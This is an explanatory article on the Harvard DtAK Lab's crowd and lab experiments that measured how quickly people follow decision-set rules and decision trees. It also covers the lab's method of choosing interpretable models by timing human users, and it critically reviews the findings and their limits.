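# The DtAK Lab's experiments on how people understand machine learning explanations

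## What the lab set out to measure

Interpretable machine learning covers models whose reasoning a person can follow, and explanations that make opaque models easier to use. The Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab (DtAK) at Harvard, led by the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez, ran experiments with Been Kim of Google and the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman to find out what makes such a model or explanation easy for people to understand. They published the results in 2018 and 2019. Two studies timed paid online workers as they applied written rules, and the later one found that newly defined concepts slowed people more than longer rules did. A third project used such timings to choose between models.

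### An untested assumption

The usual case for interpretability is that someone who can read a model can catch mistakes that its accuracy score does not show. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeats a well-known example, in which a model for predicting complications of pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Fewer of them did die, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. This pattern was in both the training data and the test data, so a better accuracy score would not have exposed the error, and researchers found it by inspecting the model.

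By 2017 the field had no agreed way to tell whether a model was readable in this sense. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two common ways researchers claimed interpretability. Some showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable and then presented an algorithm that optimized within that class. Both approaches relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this partly reasonable, since people are the right judges, but it did not show whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally easy to read, or whether every application needs the same kind of explanation. A year earlier, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016)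 had complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically".

Tests on people were uncommon. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, looked at 17 papers on the subject from a workshop's reading list. Four used data from human behaviour in their evaluation and ten did not; the other three were reviews or position papers with no method to evaluate. That was a quick scan of a small list, but larger counts since then also found few tests on people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences, one in five of which tested with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 128 of 18,254 papers did so, or 0.7%. Their figure is probably too low, because they read only the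 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed studies that used other words.

Where researchers did not test people, they often relied on a computed proxy, a property that a program can calculate from the model alone. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, list several, among them the depth of a decision tree (a flowchart of questions about the input) and the amount of overlap between rules. Proxies are attractive because a training algorithm can act on them. Instead of minimizing error alone, the algorithm minimizes

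error + λ × complexity,

where complexity is the chosen proxy and λ sets how heavily it counts. The added penalty is a regularizer.

A regularizer that favors very simple models can make them fit the data badly, so a designer wants to penalize only the kinds of complexity that trouble people, and has to know which those are. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer technical report on the 2019 study, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) observe that a tree with 5,000 nodes is clearly harder to read than one with 5. It is much less clear whether to penalize the number of nodes or the average length of a path through them. People also do not always prefer smaller models; the 2018 paper by Lage, Ross and colleagues cites a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

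### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting evaluations by how closely they match the explanation's real use. They call the closest kind application-grounded evaluations, in which real people do the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose with its help, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. A useful baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Success is strong evidence because the experiment directly tests what the system is for. However, these evaluations are expensive, and it is hard to draw general lessons from a result tied to one application and one kind of explanation.

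In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real application. Lay people can take part, so the researcher can recruit more participants for less money and control how hard the task is. The researcher might show participants two explanations and ask which is better, or give them an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output. In the second task, a participant who correctly predicts the model's output has understood the model, even if that output is wrong.

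A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people at all, only a computed proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not object to this, but they attached a condition. Proxies are most appropriate once somebody has validated the model class or the regularizer, for instance through human-grounded experiments. (They also allowed for proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.)

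This condition explains why researchers run experiments on simplified tasks. Suppose a researcher shows that people take longer with every rule added to a model. Designers can then penalize the number of rules, and cite a low count as evidence of interpretability, without recruiting participants for each new model. The DtAK Lab's studies are human-grounded in this sense, and Lage and colleagues say they ran the experiments in their 2019 study to help choose such penalties, called regularizers. The argument still depends on the simplified task resembling the real one in the ways that matter, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed identifying those ways as an open problem.

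### Simulatability

The lab turned to Lipton for something to test. In what he called the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. More concretely, the person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This property is called simulatability. No type of model has it automatically, and Lipton argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path a reader follows for any one input, so there may be two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

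Lipton left "reasonable time" to judgement. The lab measured it, recording how long people took and how often they were right.

The notion is still in use, in a looser form. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites the lab's 2019 work for a definition of simulatability as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs from its explanations. That wording no longer mentions stepping through the calculations, which suits recent work on language models, because they perform far too many calculations for anyone to follow.

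### Aliens, food and medicine

Both crowd studies, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) and its 2019 successor, used decision sets. A decision set is a list of independent if-then rules, each mapping conditions on the input to an output, so the reader can scan for the rule that applies and ignore the others. An algorithm can learn a decision set from data as a model in its own right, or fit one to imitate a more complicated model, such as a neural network, around a particular input. Instead of using a real prediction system, the lab's researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble learned ones, which let them change one property at a time.

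The researchers also had to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. Someone who reads a rule about human patients may answer from medical knowledge, which reveals little about the rule. The researchers therefore wrote rules about aliens. They told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat, or which medicine suited it, under various conditions. Nobody could know this beforehand, and in the 2019 study each question concerned a different alien, to discourage participants from carrying anything over. An on-screen dictionary listed the items in each category (bagels, rice and pasta were grains), so familiarity with the categories gave no one an advantage.

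In the food version, participants played a customer looking over a product recommendation, and in the medicine version they played a doctor checking a suggested treatment. A mistake could be fatal in the medicine version but only unpleasant in the food version. The questions had the same logical structure in both. The researchers also invented drug names that begin with the same letter as their class, such as Aerove and Adenon for antibiotics, to make them about as easy to handle as the names of foods. If the same kinds of complexity slowed people in both versions, the finding would be less likely to depend on the subject matter. However, the medical scenario was fictional, so participants' answers did not affect anyone's health.

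### One example, three tasks

The rules below adapt an example from the 2018 study, with a last line added for illustration.

```
coughing or checking the news  →  windy
weekend and windy              →  fruit and grains
rainy or laughing              →  dairy or spices
```

The top line defines "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and the lines below use it in that sense. In one example, it is the weekend and an alien is coughing.

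In the simulation task, which is the most direct test of simulatability, the participant says what the system will recommend. For example, if the alien is coughing on a weekend, coughing makes it windy, and weekend and windy together satisfy the middle line of the explanation, so the answer is a fruit and a grain.

In the verification task, participants see a proposed meal, such as an apple and rice, and judge whether it fits the rules. This one does, because an apple is a fruit and rice is a grain. The task mirrors a real situation in which a user expects a certain output and wants to check it against the model's.

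The counterfactual task asks whether the verdict on the apple and rice would change if the input changed, with laughing replacing coughing. The alien is no longer windy, so the middle line doesn't apply. Laughing triggers the bottom line, which calls for dairy or spices. The meal contains neither, so it no longer fits and the answer is yes. The answer depends on whether the verdict changes, not on whether a different line applies. If the bottom line had called for "fruit or spices", the apple would have satisfied it and the answer would have been no. Lage and colleagues connect this task to checks for fairness, where a user asks whether the model would have made the same prediction for a person of another race or gender. The task is narrower than the version Doshi-Velez and Kim had sketched, in which the participant must work out what to change to reach a desired output.

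The 2018 study covered verification, and the 2019 study used all three tasks. Its questions were harder than this example because each gave three facts about the alien, and the participant needed all three.

### What the researchers varied

The lab varied three kinds of complexity, which it chose based partly on psychology and partly on pilot studies. The most obvious was size. Earlier experiments by the psychologist Jacob Feldman had found that people have more trouble learning concepts with more complex logical forms, so a longer decision set should take longer to use. The researchers varied the number of lines and the number of terms in each output, such as the two in "fruit and grains". They did not vary the length of the conditions because participants could skim those for relevant words but had to read each output in full.

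Another was repetition, the number of times the facts about the alien appear among the rules. In the example, "weekend" occurs once. If it occurred in four lines, a reader would probably have to check all four. The psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade had argued that people spot an item at once when a single feature distinguishes it, but must check the candidates one by one when only a combination of features does. Repetition also mattered in practice because designers of decision sets already used a regularizer to discourage overlapping rules, and nobody knew how much that helped the reader.

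The remaining kind was the cognitive chunk, an intermediate concept built from conditions on the input. "Windy" is an explicit chunk, because the rules define it and give it a name. The same chunk can also be implicit, with its conditions written out wherever the rules use it:

```
weekend and (coughing or checking the news)  →  fruit and grains
rainy or laughing                            →  dairy or spices
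```

Every input still leads to the same output. There is one fewer line and no new word to remember, but the line that used the chunk is longer, and a larger set would repeat the conditions in every rule that needed them.

One reason to prefer the named version came from George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and that one item can be a chunk of several smaller ones. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. But those chunks are already familiar, whereas every participant had to learn this sense of "windy", which also takes effort. The researchers expected the names to save more effort than they took to learn, so they predicted that people would answer faster when the rules named their chunks.

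## Crowd experiments on which rules are hard to follow, 2018 and 2019

The lab first tested its predictions on the verification task alone. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Menaka Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 100 for each of six experiments. The experiments tested size, chunks and repetition, each once with the food rules and once with the medicine rules. In the second half of 2018, Lage and colleagues ran six similar experiments with newly recruited workers and added the simulation and counterfactual tasks. They published the results in 2019.

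Pilot trials had settled much of the procedure. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers asked people to hurry or set a time limit, because people guessed rather than risk giving no answer. In both studies the researchers therefore told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Speed and accuracy also depended on where the boxes sat on the screen, whether the rules came as a list or as paragraphs, and whether a rule began with its condition or its conclusion. The lab kept the arrangement that gave the highest accuracy and satisfaction, so its results describe rules in a fairly readable format. The pilots showed no significant difference between "and" and "or", so the main experiments varied the number of terms in an output and not the word that joined them.

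### Verification only, 2018

In the size experiments, the decision sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and each output had 2 or 5 terms. The chunk experiments used one to five chunks, explicit in half the questions and implicit in the rest. In the repetition experiments, each fact about the alien appeared one to five times, while the number and length of the lines stayed the same. Each participant answered 10 or 12 questions. The proposed meal or medicine fitted the rules half the time.

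Everyone began with a tutorial and practice questions. Narayanan and colleagues excluded people who did not get a full set of practice questions right, and one person who spent more than ten minutes on a single question, which left 452 of the 600 participants. For each experiment they fitted a linear regression to estimate how many seconds each extra line, chunk or repetition added. They used the times of correct answers only, and subtracted each participant's average so that slow readers would not distort the estimates.

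Each extra line added 3.8 seconds in the food version and 3.3 in the medicine version. Each chunk added 8.4 and 4.6 seconds, and each repetition 2.4 and 2.1. Each extra output term added less than two seconds in either version.

Accuracy changed little, but in the medicine version people made more mistakes as the rules got longer and fewer as the number of chunks rose. Both trends were statistically significant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully, though they add that their experiments could not test this.

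### All three tasks, 2019

The second study was larger, with 150 workers in each experiment and 900 in all. Depending on the experiment, the decision sets varied in size (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output), in chunks (1, 3 or 5, explicit or implicit), or in repetitions (2 to 5). Each worker took part in one experiment, which covered one kind of complexity and one subject matter, and did all three tasks at every level of that complexity. Comparing workers with themselves keeps differences in ability from blurring the effect of, say, a longer rule set. Lage and colleagues judged it impractical to have every worker do every experiment on Mechanical Turk because the session would have been far longer.

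Workers had two attempts at three practice questions, one for each task, and had to get all three right in the same attempt. The researchers excluded the majority, who failed to do this, and six others who took more than five minutes on one question. That left 367 of the 900 workers for analysis.

They also corrected for the number of tests they ran. A researcher who runs many tests will find some "significant" results by chance, and the Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The 2019 analysis had 66, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.0008. (The 2018 study used the same correction with 30 tests.)

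Each chunk added about 6 seconds in both versions. Each line added about 1 second, and each output term added 2.4 seconds in the medicine version and 1.6 in the food version. The estimates for each repetition were 1.9 and 0.9 seconds, neither significant. No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had asked people to put accuracy first, so harder questions took longer instead of producing more errors. In their technical report, they expect the effects to appear in accuracy instead if people had limited time.

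People answered simulation questions fastest. Verification took between 4 and 16 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer. Counterfactual questions were the slowest in every experiment except the medicine version of the chunk experiment, where verification took longer. People also answered counterfactual questions least accurately. In the size experiments, their odds of answering one correctly were about a fifth of their odds on a simulation question, even though counterfactual questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing would be right half the time. Lage and colleagues suggest that people doing verification and counterfactual tasks first simulate the rules and then do an extra check.

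Practice may partly explain why participants did better on simulation questions than on verification questions. Lage and colleagues explain in a workshop paper on the food experiments that the questions came in blocks of three with the same logical structure but different words. Verification always came first, simulation second and the counterfactual question last, so participants reached each simulation question just after working through a similar set of rules. Practice cannot explain why counterfactual questions usually took longest, since they came last.

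In the text of the 2019 publications, line count and output length significantly affected response time only in the food version, but in the results table this is true only of the medicine version. Several other effects differ in the same way, as if someone had swapped the labels. The table is probably right, because its food column matches the figures in the workshop paper, which covered only food. The figures here follow the table. The ranking of the kinds of complexity is the same either way, because chunks had a significant effect in both versions.

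### Comparing chunks, lines and repetition

Lage and colleagues rank chunks as the kind of complexity with the largest effect on response time, followed by size and then repetition. The estimates in seconds per unit do not establish this ranking by themselves, because a designer might add eight lines to a model but only one or two concepts. Multiplying each estimate by the range that the researchers tested gives a fairer comparison. The table shows the results in seconds, with "n.s." for estimates that were not significant after the correction.

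| Change | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5 chunks | 34 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| From 2 to 10 lines | 30 | 26 | 8 (n.s.) | 9 |
| From 2 to 5 terms per output | 4 (n.s.) | 5 (n.s.) | 5 (n.s.) | 7 |
| More repetition (1 to 5 in 2018, 2 to 5 in 2019) | 10 | 9 (n.s.) | 3 (n.s.) | 6 (n.s.) |

In the 2019 study, chunks clearly increased response time the most. In the 2018 study, lines mattered about as much as chunks, and in the medicine version they mattered more. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that adding lines produced the biggest increases in response time. The evidence for ranking chunks first therefore comes mainly from the 2019 study. It is unclear why each line added about three times as much response time in the earlier study.

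The evidence that repetition is harmless is also weaker than the ranking suggests. In the 2018 study, repetition slowed people significantly in the food version. The 2019 study did not detect an effect, but its estimates, though smaller, were imprecise, and it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in 2018. For the medicine version, the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 5 seconds per repetition, which includes the 2018 figure.

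The kinds of complexity are also hard to compare because the six experiments used different groups of workers, whom Lage and colleagues recruited one after another between July and December 2018. They defended this in a footnote by saying that they made no direct comparisons between experiments, but the ranking compares chunks, measured in one group, with lines, measured in another. Subtracting each person's average removes differences in general speed, but one group might still have been more sensitive to added complexity than another. The ranking is more credible because the order was the same for the food rules and the medicine rules, which were tested on different people.

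### Why named concepts slowed people down

Contrary to the lab's prediction, people answered more slowly when the rules defined a chunk and gave it a name. With implicit chunks, they were faster by 15 seconds in the food version and 12 in the medicine version of the 2018 study, and by 8 and 13 seconds in the 2019 study. All four differences were significant. Participants in the 2018 study also tended to rate the implicit form more highly, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

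Each explicit chunk needs an extra line for its definition, so the extra lines might account for the whole difference in response time. Narayanan and colleagues thought they accounted for only part of it, and the published estimates allow a rough check. The questions had three chunks on average, so the explicit versions had about three more lines. At the time per line estimated in 2018, three lines would take 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the difference. At the 2019 estimate, they would take only 3 or 4 seconds, between a quarter and two-fifths of it.

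This check treats a definition like any other line, but a definition probably takes more work. In the size experiments, readers could skip many of the added lines, but they could not skip a definition. Suppose an alien is coughing. With an implicit chunk, the reader finds "coughing" in a rule that gives the output. With an explicit chunk, the reader finds "coughing" in the definition of "windy" and then has to search the rules again for "windy", which is not among the facts about the alien.

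The researchers suggested that definitions may make a decision set harder to scan, or that people may prefer to resolve the answer in one long line instead of two short ones. They proposed highlighting the relevant terms to see whether the difference would shrink. They also asked whether it would persist if the concept were more familiar or the rules used it more often. These experiments were unfavourable to names on both counts, because the meanings were new to every participant and, in the 2019 study, each named chunk appeared only twice after its definition, so the name saved little reading. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work by Ute Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognized sometimes made simulation faster. A doctor who already knows what "hypertensive" means might well prefer the word to a list of blood-pressure thresholds, but neither study tested such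 a case.

### Limits of the design

The most important limitation is that each extra chunk added a step of reasoning, whether or not the rules gave the chunk a name. The researchers made every chunk necessary for the answer so that participants could not skim for the relevant one. The figure of 6 seconds per chunk averages over named and unnamed chunks, so it measures the time taken by an additional step and cannot show that introducing a new term slows readers in itself. In a real decision set with five defined concepts, a particular case might depend on only one of them, and the other four might slow the reader little more than ordinary lines would.

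Another limit is that the researchers wrote the rules by hand, making only one decision set for each combination of levels and reusing it with different words. If the set with three implicit chunks happened to be unusually easy, the analysis could not separate that from the effect of the chunks themselves. Learned rules may also combine several kinds of complexity at once. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reports no significant effect of an explanation's complexity in a user study that used rules and numerical weights to explain predictions about wine and mushrooms. Complexity was a side issue in that study, and a null result depends on how widely the researchers varied it, but the result is a reason not to apply the lab's estimates in seconds to other materials.

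The 2019 study excluded 59% of its workers from the analysis, compared with 25% in the 2018 study, where workers had only one task to learn. The researchers wanted to remove people who rushed through for the money and keep those with a basic ability to handle logical rules, since real users would usually have some training. That aim is reasonable, but the exclusions raise the average accuracy and leave out people who might have learned the tasks with more practice. Most of those who remained lived in the United States or Canada and had at least a bachelor's degree. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were hard for lay people, and leave open whether Mechanical Turk is a suitable place to test explanations meant for experts.

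The response times also come only from correct answers. If the people who would have taken longest on a difficult question tended to get it wrong, their times are missing and the estimates understate how much the difficulty slowed people. The data do include the times for lucky guesses on the yes-or-no questions, which may have been quick.

The way workers were paid gave them a reason to hurry despite the instructions. In the 2019 study they received a flat $3 for a session that lasted 19 minutes on average, or a little over $9 an hour, so finishing sooner raised their hourly pay. This incentive matters most for the difficulty ratings participants gave after each answer, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ratings largely followed response time, and chunks, lines and output terms all made the rules seem significantly harder. But Lage and colleagues point out that workers may have disliked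 slow questions because those questions lowered their hourly pay.

The agreement between the food and medicine versions is one of the study's better-supported results. Of 21 effects that were significant in at least one version, 19 clearly pointed the same way in both, and none clearly reversed. However, the two versions had identical logic and differed only in their words and imagined stakes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation mAP* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) tested logical explanations in three settings that differed more from one another: highway driving, emergency triage and the hand game chopsticks. The setting, the size of the formula and the use of negation all significantly affected how well people understood the explanations. This suggests that changing a puzzle's vocabulary may affect understanding less than changing the situation it describes.

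### The two recommendations

Lage and colleagues suggest that designers of decision sets worry less about overlap between rules, which is a form of repetition, and more about length and about whether and how a model introduces new concepts.

The case for penalizing length is fairly good, since longer sets slowed people in both studies. The advice on concepts needs more care, because a penalty on the number of named concepts could push an algorithm to write the same conditions out in full. These experiments suggest that readers would cope well with that when a concept appears only twice, but they don't show whether readers would cope when it appears twenty times. The advice to relax the penalty on overlap is the least certain, given the slowdown in the 2018 study.

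Lage and colleagues recommended using only the simulation task in future experiments, because it took the least time and ranked the kinds of complexity in the same order as the harder counterfactual task. They based this comparison on average times. Their regressions estimated a single effect of each kind of complexity across all three tasks, so they did not test whether the effect differed between tasks. They also suggested that researchers might be able to rely on people's ratings of difficulty, but wanted further study first because speed was linked to pay.

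## Choosing models by timing the people who use them

The lab ran its crowd studies to find out which kinds of complexity designers should penalize. Even when designers know this, they still have to write the penalty as a formula, which may not suit the next dataset. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage and colleagues tried to do without the formula. They trained hundreds of accurate models, timed people using a few of them, and used the times to choose which model to test next.

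### Measuring the prior

Their aim was to find the model M that maximizes

p(X|M) × p(M),

where X is the data. The first factor, the likelihood, is high when the model fits the data well. The second, the prior, is high for models that the designer favors for other reasons, in this case because people find them easy to use. The model with the highest product is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution.

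This is closely related to training with a regularizer. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, −log p(X|M) − log p(M), which has the same form as error plus a penalty for complexity. For example, penalizing the absolute size of a regression's coefficients amounts to a prior belief that most of them are close to zero. Designers usually write the prior as a formula, but Lage and colleagues measured it in experiments with people.

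Lage and colleagues handled accuracy with a cutoff. Their likelihood formula gives full credit to any model whose error is below a threshold, and in practice they discarded every model that missed it. They treated the remaining models as equally accurate and searched for the one with the highest prior. A conference reviewer of their paper suggested describing the method this way, without the probabilities.

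With this cutoff, the researchers may choose a model that is less accurate than the best one available. On a dataset about whether mushrooms are edible or poisonous, decision trees could reach 100% accuracy, but the researchers accepted any tree above 95% so that they would have a variety to choose from. That difference would matter to someone who planned to eat the mushrooms. On census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the best trees reached 83% and the cutoff was 80%.

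The prior depends on the human-interpretability score. For an input x and a model M, people do the simulation task, and the score is

- time cap − mean response time, if the mean is at or below the cap
- 0, if the mean is above the cap.

A model's prior is proportional to its average score over all inputs. The researchers couldn't test people on every input, so they used a small sample. For example, suppose the cap is 60 seconds and people take 20, 34 and 70 seconds on average to simulate a tree on three inputs. The scores are 40, 26 and 0, and the tree's average is 22.

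This formula does not account for whether people answer correctly. A reviewer pointed out that a model should count as hard to interpret if people simulate it quickly but wrongly. The omission mattered little in the experiments that followed, where participants got more than 85% of answers right, but it could matter with less careful participants.

### Deciding which model to test next

The researchers trained 500 decision trees for each of three datasets: mushrooms, census records and an artificial dataset of their own. They randomly varied the settings, including the maximum depth, to make the trees differ. Timing people on all 500 would have been impractical, so they timed people on a few trees and used a Gaussian process to predict the times for the rest.

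A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from the known values of similar cases. If people simulate one tree quickly, it predicts that they will also simulate similar trees quickly. Each prediction comes with an uncertainty, which is larger the less a tree resembles those people have already tried.

The next model to test is the one with the lowest value of

predicted time − κ × uncertainty,

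where κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Lage and colleagues found that κ = 1 worked well. The table shows how the rule works with invented numbers, in seconds.

| Untested tree | Predicted time | Uncertainty | Difference (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| B | 28 | 9 | 19 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Tree A has the fastest predicted time, but people try B next because it could be much faster than A. If they take 35 seconds on B, the predicted times for trees like B go up, and people probably try A next. With κ = 0, people would have tried A first, and the search would tend to stay close to trees already found to be fast.

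This method depends on how similarity between trees is measured. The researchers compared trees by how heavily they relied on each feature of the input. A reviewer objected that models can be similar by this measure and still differ greatly in how easy they are to read. For example, a regression with a few large coefficients would look much like the same regression with many tiny coefficients added. Trees could have the same problem, because a small tree and a large one may rely mainly on the same features. The search would then predict response times poorly and waste some of its few tests.

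### Small trees in place of neural networks

People cannot step through a neural network, so the researchers adapted a method by Marco Ribeiro and others that explains one prediction at a time. For a given input, a program generates 10,000 slightly different versions and records the network's prediction for each. It then fits a decision tree that predicts whether the network's prediction stays the same or changes. The program deepens the tree, up to ten levels, until it matches the network at least 90% of the time. People would simulate this local tree instead of the network.

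The program can't fit a useful tree if the network gives nearly all the versions the same answer. In practice the researchers did not fit one when more than three-quarters of the versions fell on the same side. They treated such an input as far from the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, and gave it the maximum score, as if people had answered in no time. A network's overall score is therefore

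(share of inputs far from the boundary × time cap) + (share near it × average score of their local trees).

This can favor a network whose explanations are hard to use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cap is 60 seconds. One network has 90% of its inputs far from the boundary and local trees that take 50 seconds to simulate, so it scores 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55. Another has half its inputs far from the boundary and local trees that take 15 seconds, so it scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 45 = 52.5. The first network scores higher even though its trees take more than three times as long to simulate.

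There is some reason to give those inputs full marks, since a local explanation has little to describe when small changes to an input rarely affect the prediction. But a user may still want to know why the network gives that prediction throughout the region, which the score doesn't measure. One reviewer called the local explanations the least convincing part of the paper, because a network can be easy to explain around each input and still be hard to understand as a whole. Another suggested searching over explanation methods as well as networks, since a method that suits one network may suit another badly.

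Lage and colleagues tested this part only in computer simulation, so no participants worked through the local trees. They used 250 networks that predicted the type of forest covering a piece of land.

### Simulations with computed proxies

In the simulations, the researchers used four computed proxies for people's response times: the number of nodes in a tree, the number of features it uses, the average length of the path an input follows, and the average number of different features on that path. The first two describe the whole tree, and the other two describe the work needed for one prediction. Lipton had drawn the same distinction between two versions of simulatability.

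The researchers first checked how much it matters if a designer picks the wrong proxy. They took the best model by one proxy and looked up its rank by another. Some of these models ranked far lower, so a designer who minimizes the number of nodes could miss the best model if people care about path length. The proxies also disagreed in a different pattern on the artificial dataset than on the real ones, which suggests that artificial data are a poor guide to how much the choice of proxy matters.

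Testing people has the opposite weakness, because it measures the right thing but on only a few inputs. To see how much this matters, the researchers computed a proxy on a small sample of inputs and checked where the truly best model ranked. Using the right proxy on as many inputs as people could manage often worked better than computing the wrong proxy exactly. This held for trees and neural networks, although the networks needed more inputs.

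The result supports the basic idea of the method, but the simulation used path lengths, which are the same every time a program measures the same input. Response times vary from person to person, and the same person may take 15 seconds on one attempt and 25 on the next. This variation is a large source of error, so an experiment with people would need more measurements than the simulation suggests.

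Finally, the researchers ran the whole search 100 times for each proxy, testing ten models each time, and compared it with picking ten models at random. The search found better models for all four proxies. Random picking is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because the best of ten random picks from 500 models would rank about 45th on average if there were no ties.

### Ten rounds with machine learning researchers

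For the experiments with people, Lage and colleagues recruited graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. Participants saw a diagram of a decision tree and the values of the features it used, and worked out its prediction. Each round had eight questions about one tree. The researchers fed the group's average time into the Gaussian process and used it to choose the tree for the next round. After ten rounds, participants did two more for comparison, using trees that scored best on a computed proxy.

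Response times fell over the ten rounds on both datasets. The search reached trees with the fewest features on the census data, and trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths on the mushroom data, although it had no access to these measures. None of the differences were statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the small number of participants.

Participants might also have become faster through practice. To check this, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person's average time fell by about 2 seconds between the first and last attempts, which the researchers considered small compared with the improvement during the search. Repeating identical questions should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of practice, so the check is reassuring, but one person's times cannot show how much seven or nine others improved with practice. A second group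 that saw ten randomly chosen trees would have been a better comparison.

People used the trees found by the search about as fast as the trees chosen by a computed proxy, but no faster. A reviewer regarded this as the paper's main weakness and asked what a designer gains by involving people if minimizing path length works just as well. The researchers suggested in reply that the experiments could count as evidence for using these proxies in future. The reviewer agreed, but thought it would be simpler to test the proxies directly, by giving people trees that differ in path length or number of features and seeing which they find easier.

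The search could still help a designer who does not know which proxy to use, because it found good trees without that information. But the designer could also time people on the best tree by each of the four proxies. That would take four rounds instead of ten, and the experiments give no reason to expect a worse result.

### The failed pilot on Mechanical Turk

Lage and colleagues first hoped to run the search on Mechanical Turk, where the lab had run its crowd studies. But the search chooses each tree only after people have finished with the last one, and calling the same workers back for every round would have been hard. Each tree would therefore have needed new workers, making differences between trees hard to separate from differences between workers.

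In a pilot, 33 workers simulated a tree with medium-length paths and 24 simulated one with long paths. They averaged 31.6 seconds on the medium-path tree and 30.9 seconds on the long-path tree, which should have been harder. The medians were in the expected order, at 26.9 and 30.3 seconds. Based on the published standard errors, the real difference between the averages could have been as much as 7 or 8 seconds in either direction. A full search with groups of this size would have cost around $1,000 and might still not have distinguished good trees from bad ones.

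The researchers concluded that interpretability studies should involve the people who will use the models, since they are likely to know the task better and have more patience. The advice is sensible, but the experiments do not really test it, because the machine learning researchers who took part were not the intended users of a model about mushrooms or incomes. They also had more expertise than the Turk workers and, unlike them, took part in every round. Keeping the same people removes much of the variation by itself, so it may have helped more than their expertise did.

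### Do different tasks need different proxies?

Lage and colleagues write in their abstract that the results suggest that "different proxies are preferred on different tasks". "Tasks" is misleading, because participants did the same task, simulation, on both the census and mushroom datasets. The experiments therefore could not show whether someone checking a model for errors needs a different kind of simplicity from someone predicting its output.

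Even for datasets, the evidence is thin, because the researchers ran the search only once on each. A search with a different starting tree might have ended at a different tree. The trees it found also differed in many ways besides the counts the researchers tracked, so a tree with few features may be quick to use for another reason, such as familiar features or a clear layout. Participants were used to reading decision trees, and might have handled long paths or many features better than other people would.

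The simulations provide stronger support for a more modest claim, that the choice of proxy can change which model comes out best, and this doesn't depend on people. The human experiments could suggest, but not establish, that people's preferences switch from one proxy to another. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, a later project from Doshi-Velez's group that did vary the task, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that people needed different properties in an explanation for different tasks. To keep costs down, they first tried the explanations on simulated users, small decision trees trained to do each task, and then tested the promising ones on people.

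### Later ways of putting people into the choice

Later researchers have also let people influence the choice of model, but usually by asking for their opinions instead of timing them. The method most similar to the lab's appeared in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021). Its models were mathematical formulas, which a program gradually improved over about ten minutes while a user compared two at a time and clicked on the one that seemed easier to interpret. A neural network learned from these clicks and guided the program toward formulas the user would like. Uncertainty helped determine what to ask about next, as in the lab's search.

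Virgolin and colleagues tried this with 61 engineering students. For the more complex formulas on a housing dataset, students preferred those from their own session to those a program had kept short, by about 20%. On a credit dataset they preferred the short ones by about 7%, and for simple formulas the method made little difference. As in the lab's experiments, involving people gave at most a modest gain over a good computed proxy.

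More recent work often starts from the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit the data almost equally well. Lage and colleagues sampled such a set by training trees with random settings. According to *VAR* (2025), algorithms can now list the entire set for decision trees, and a tool called TimberTrek lets people browse it. This would improve the first step of the lab's method, but someone browsing the models still has to decide which one is easiest to use.

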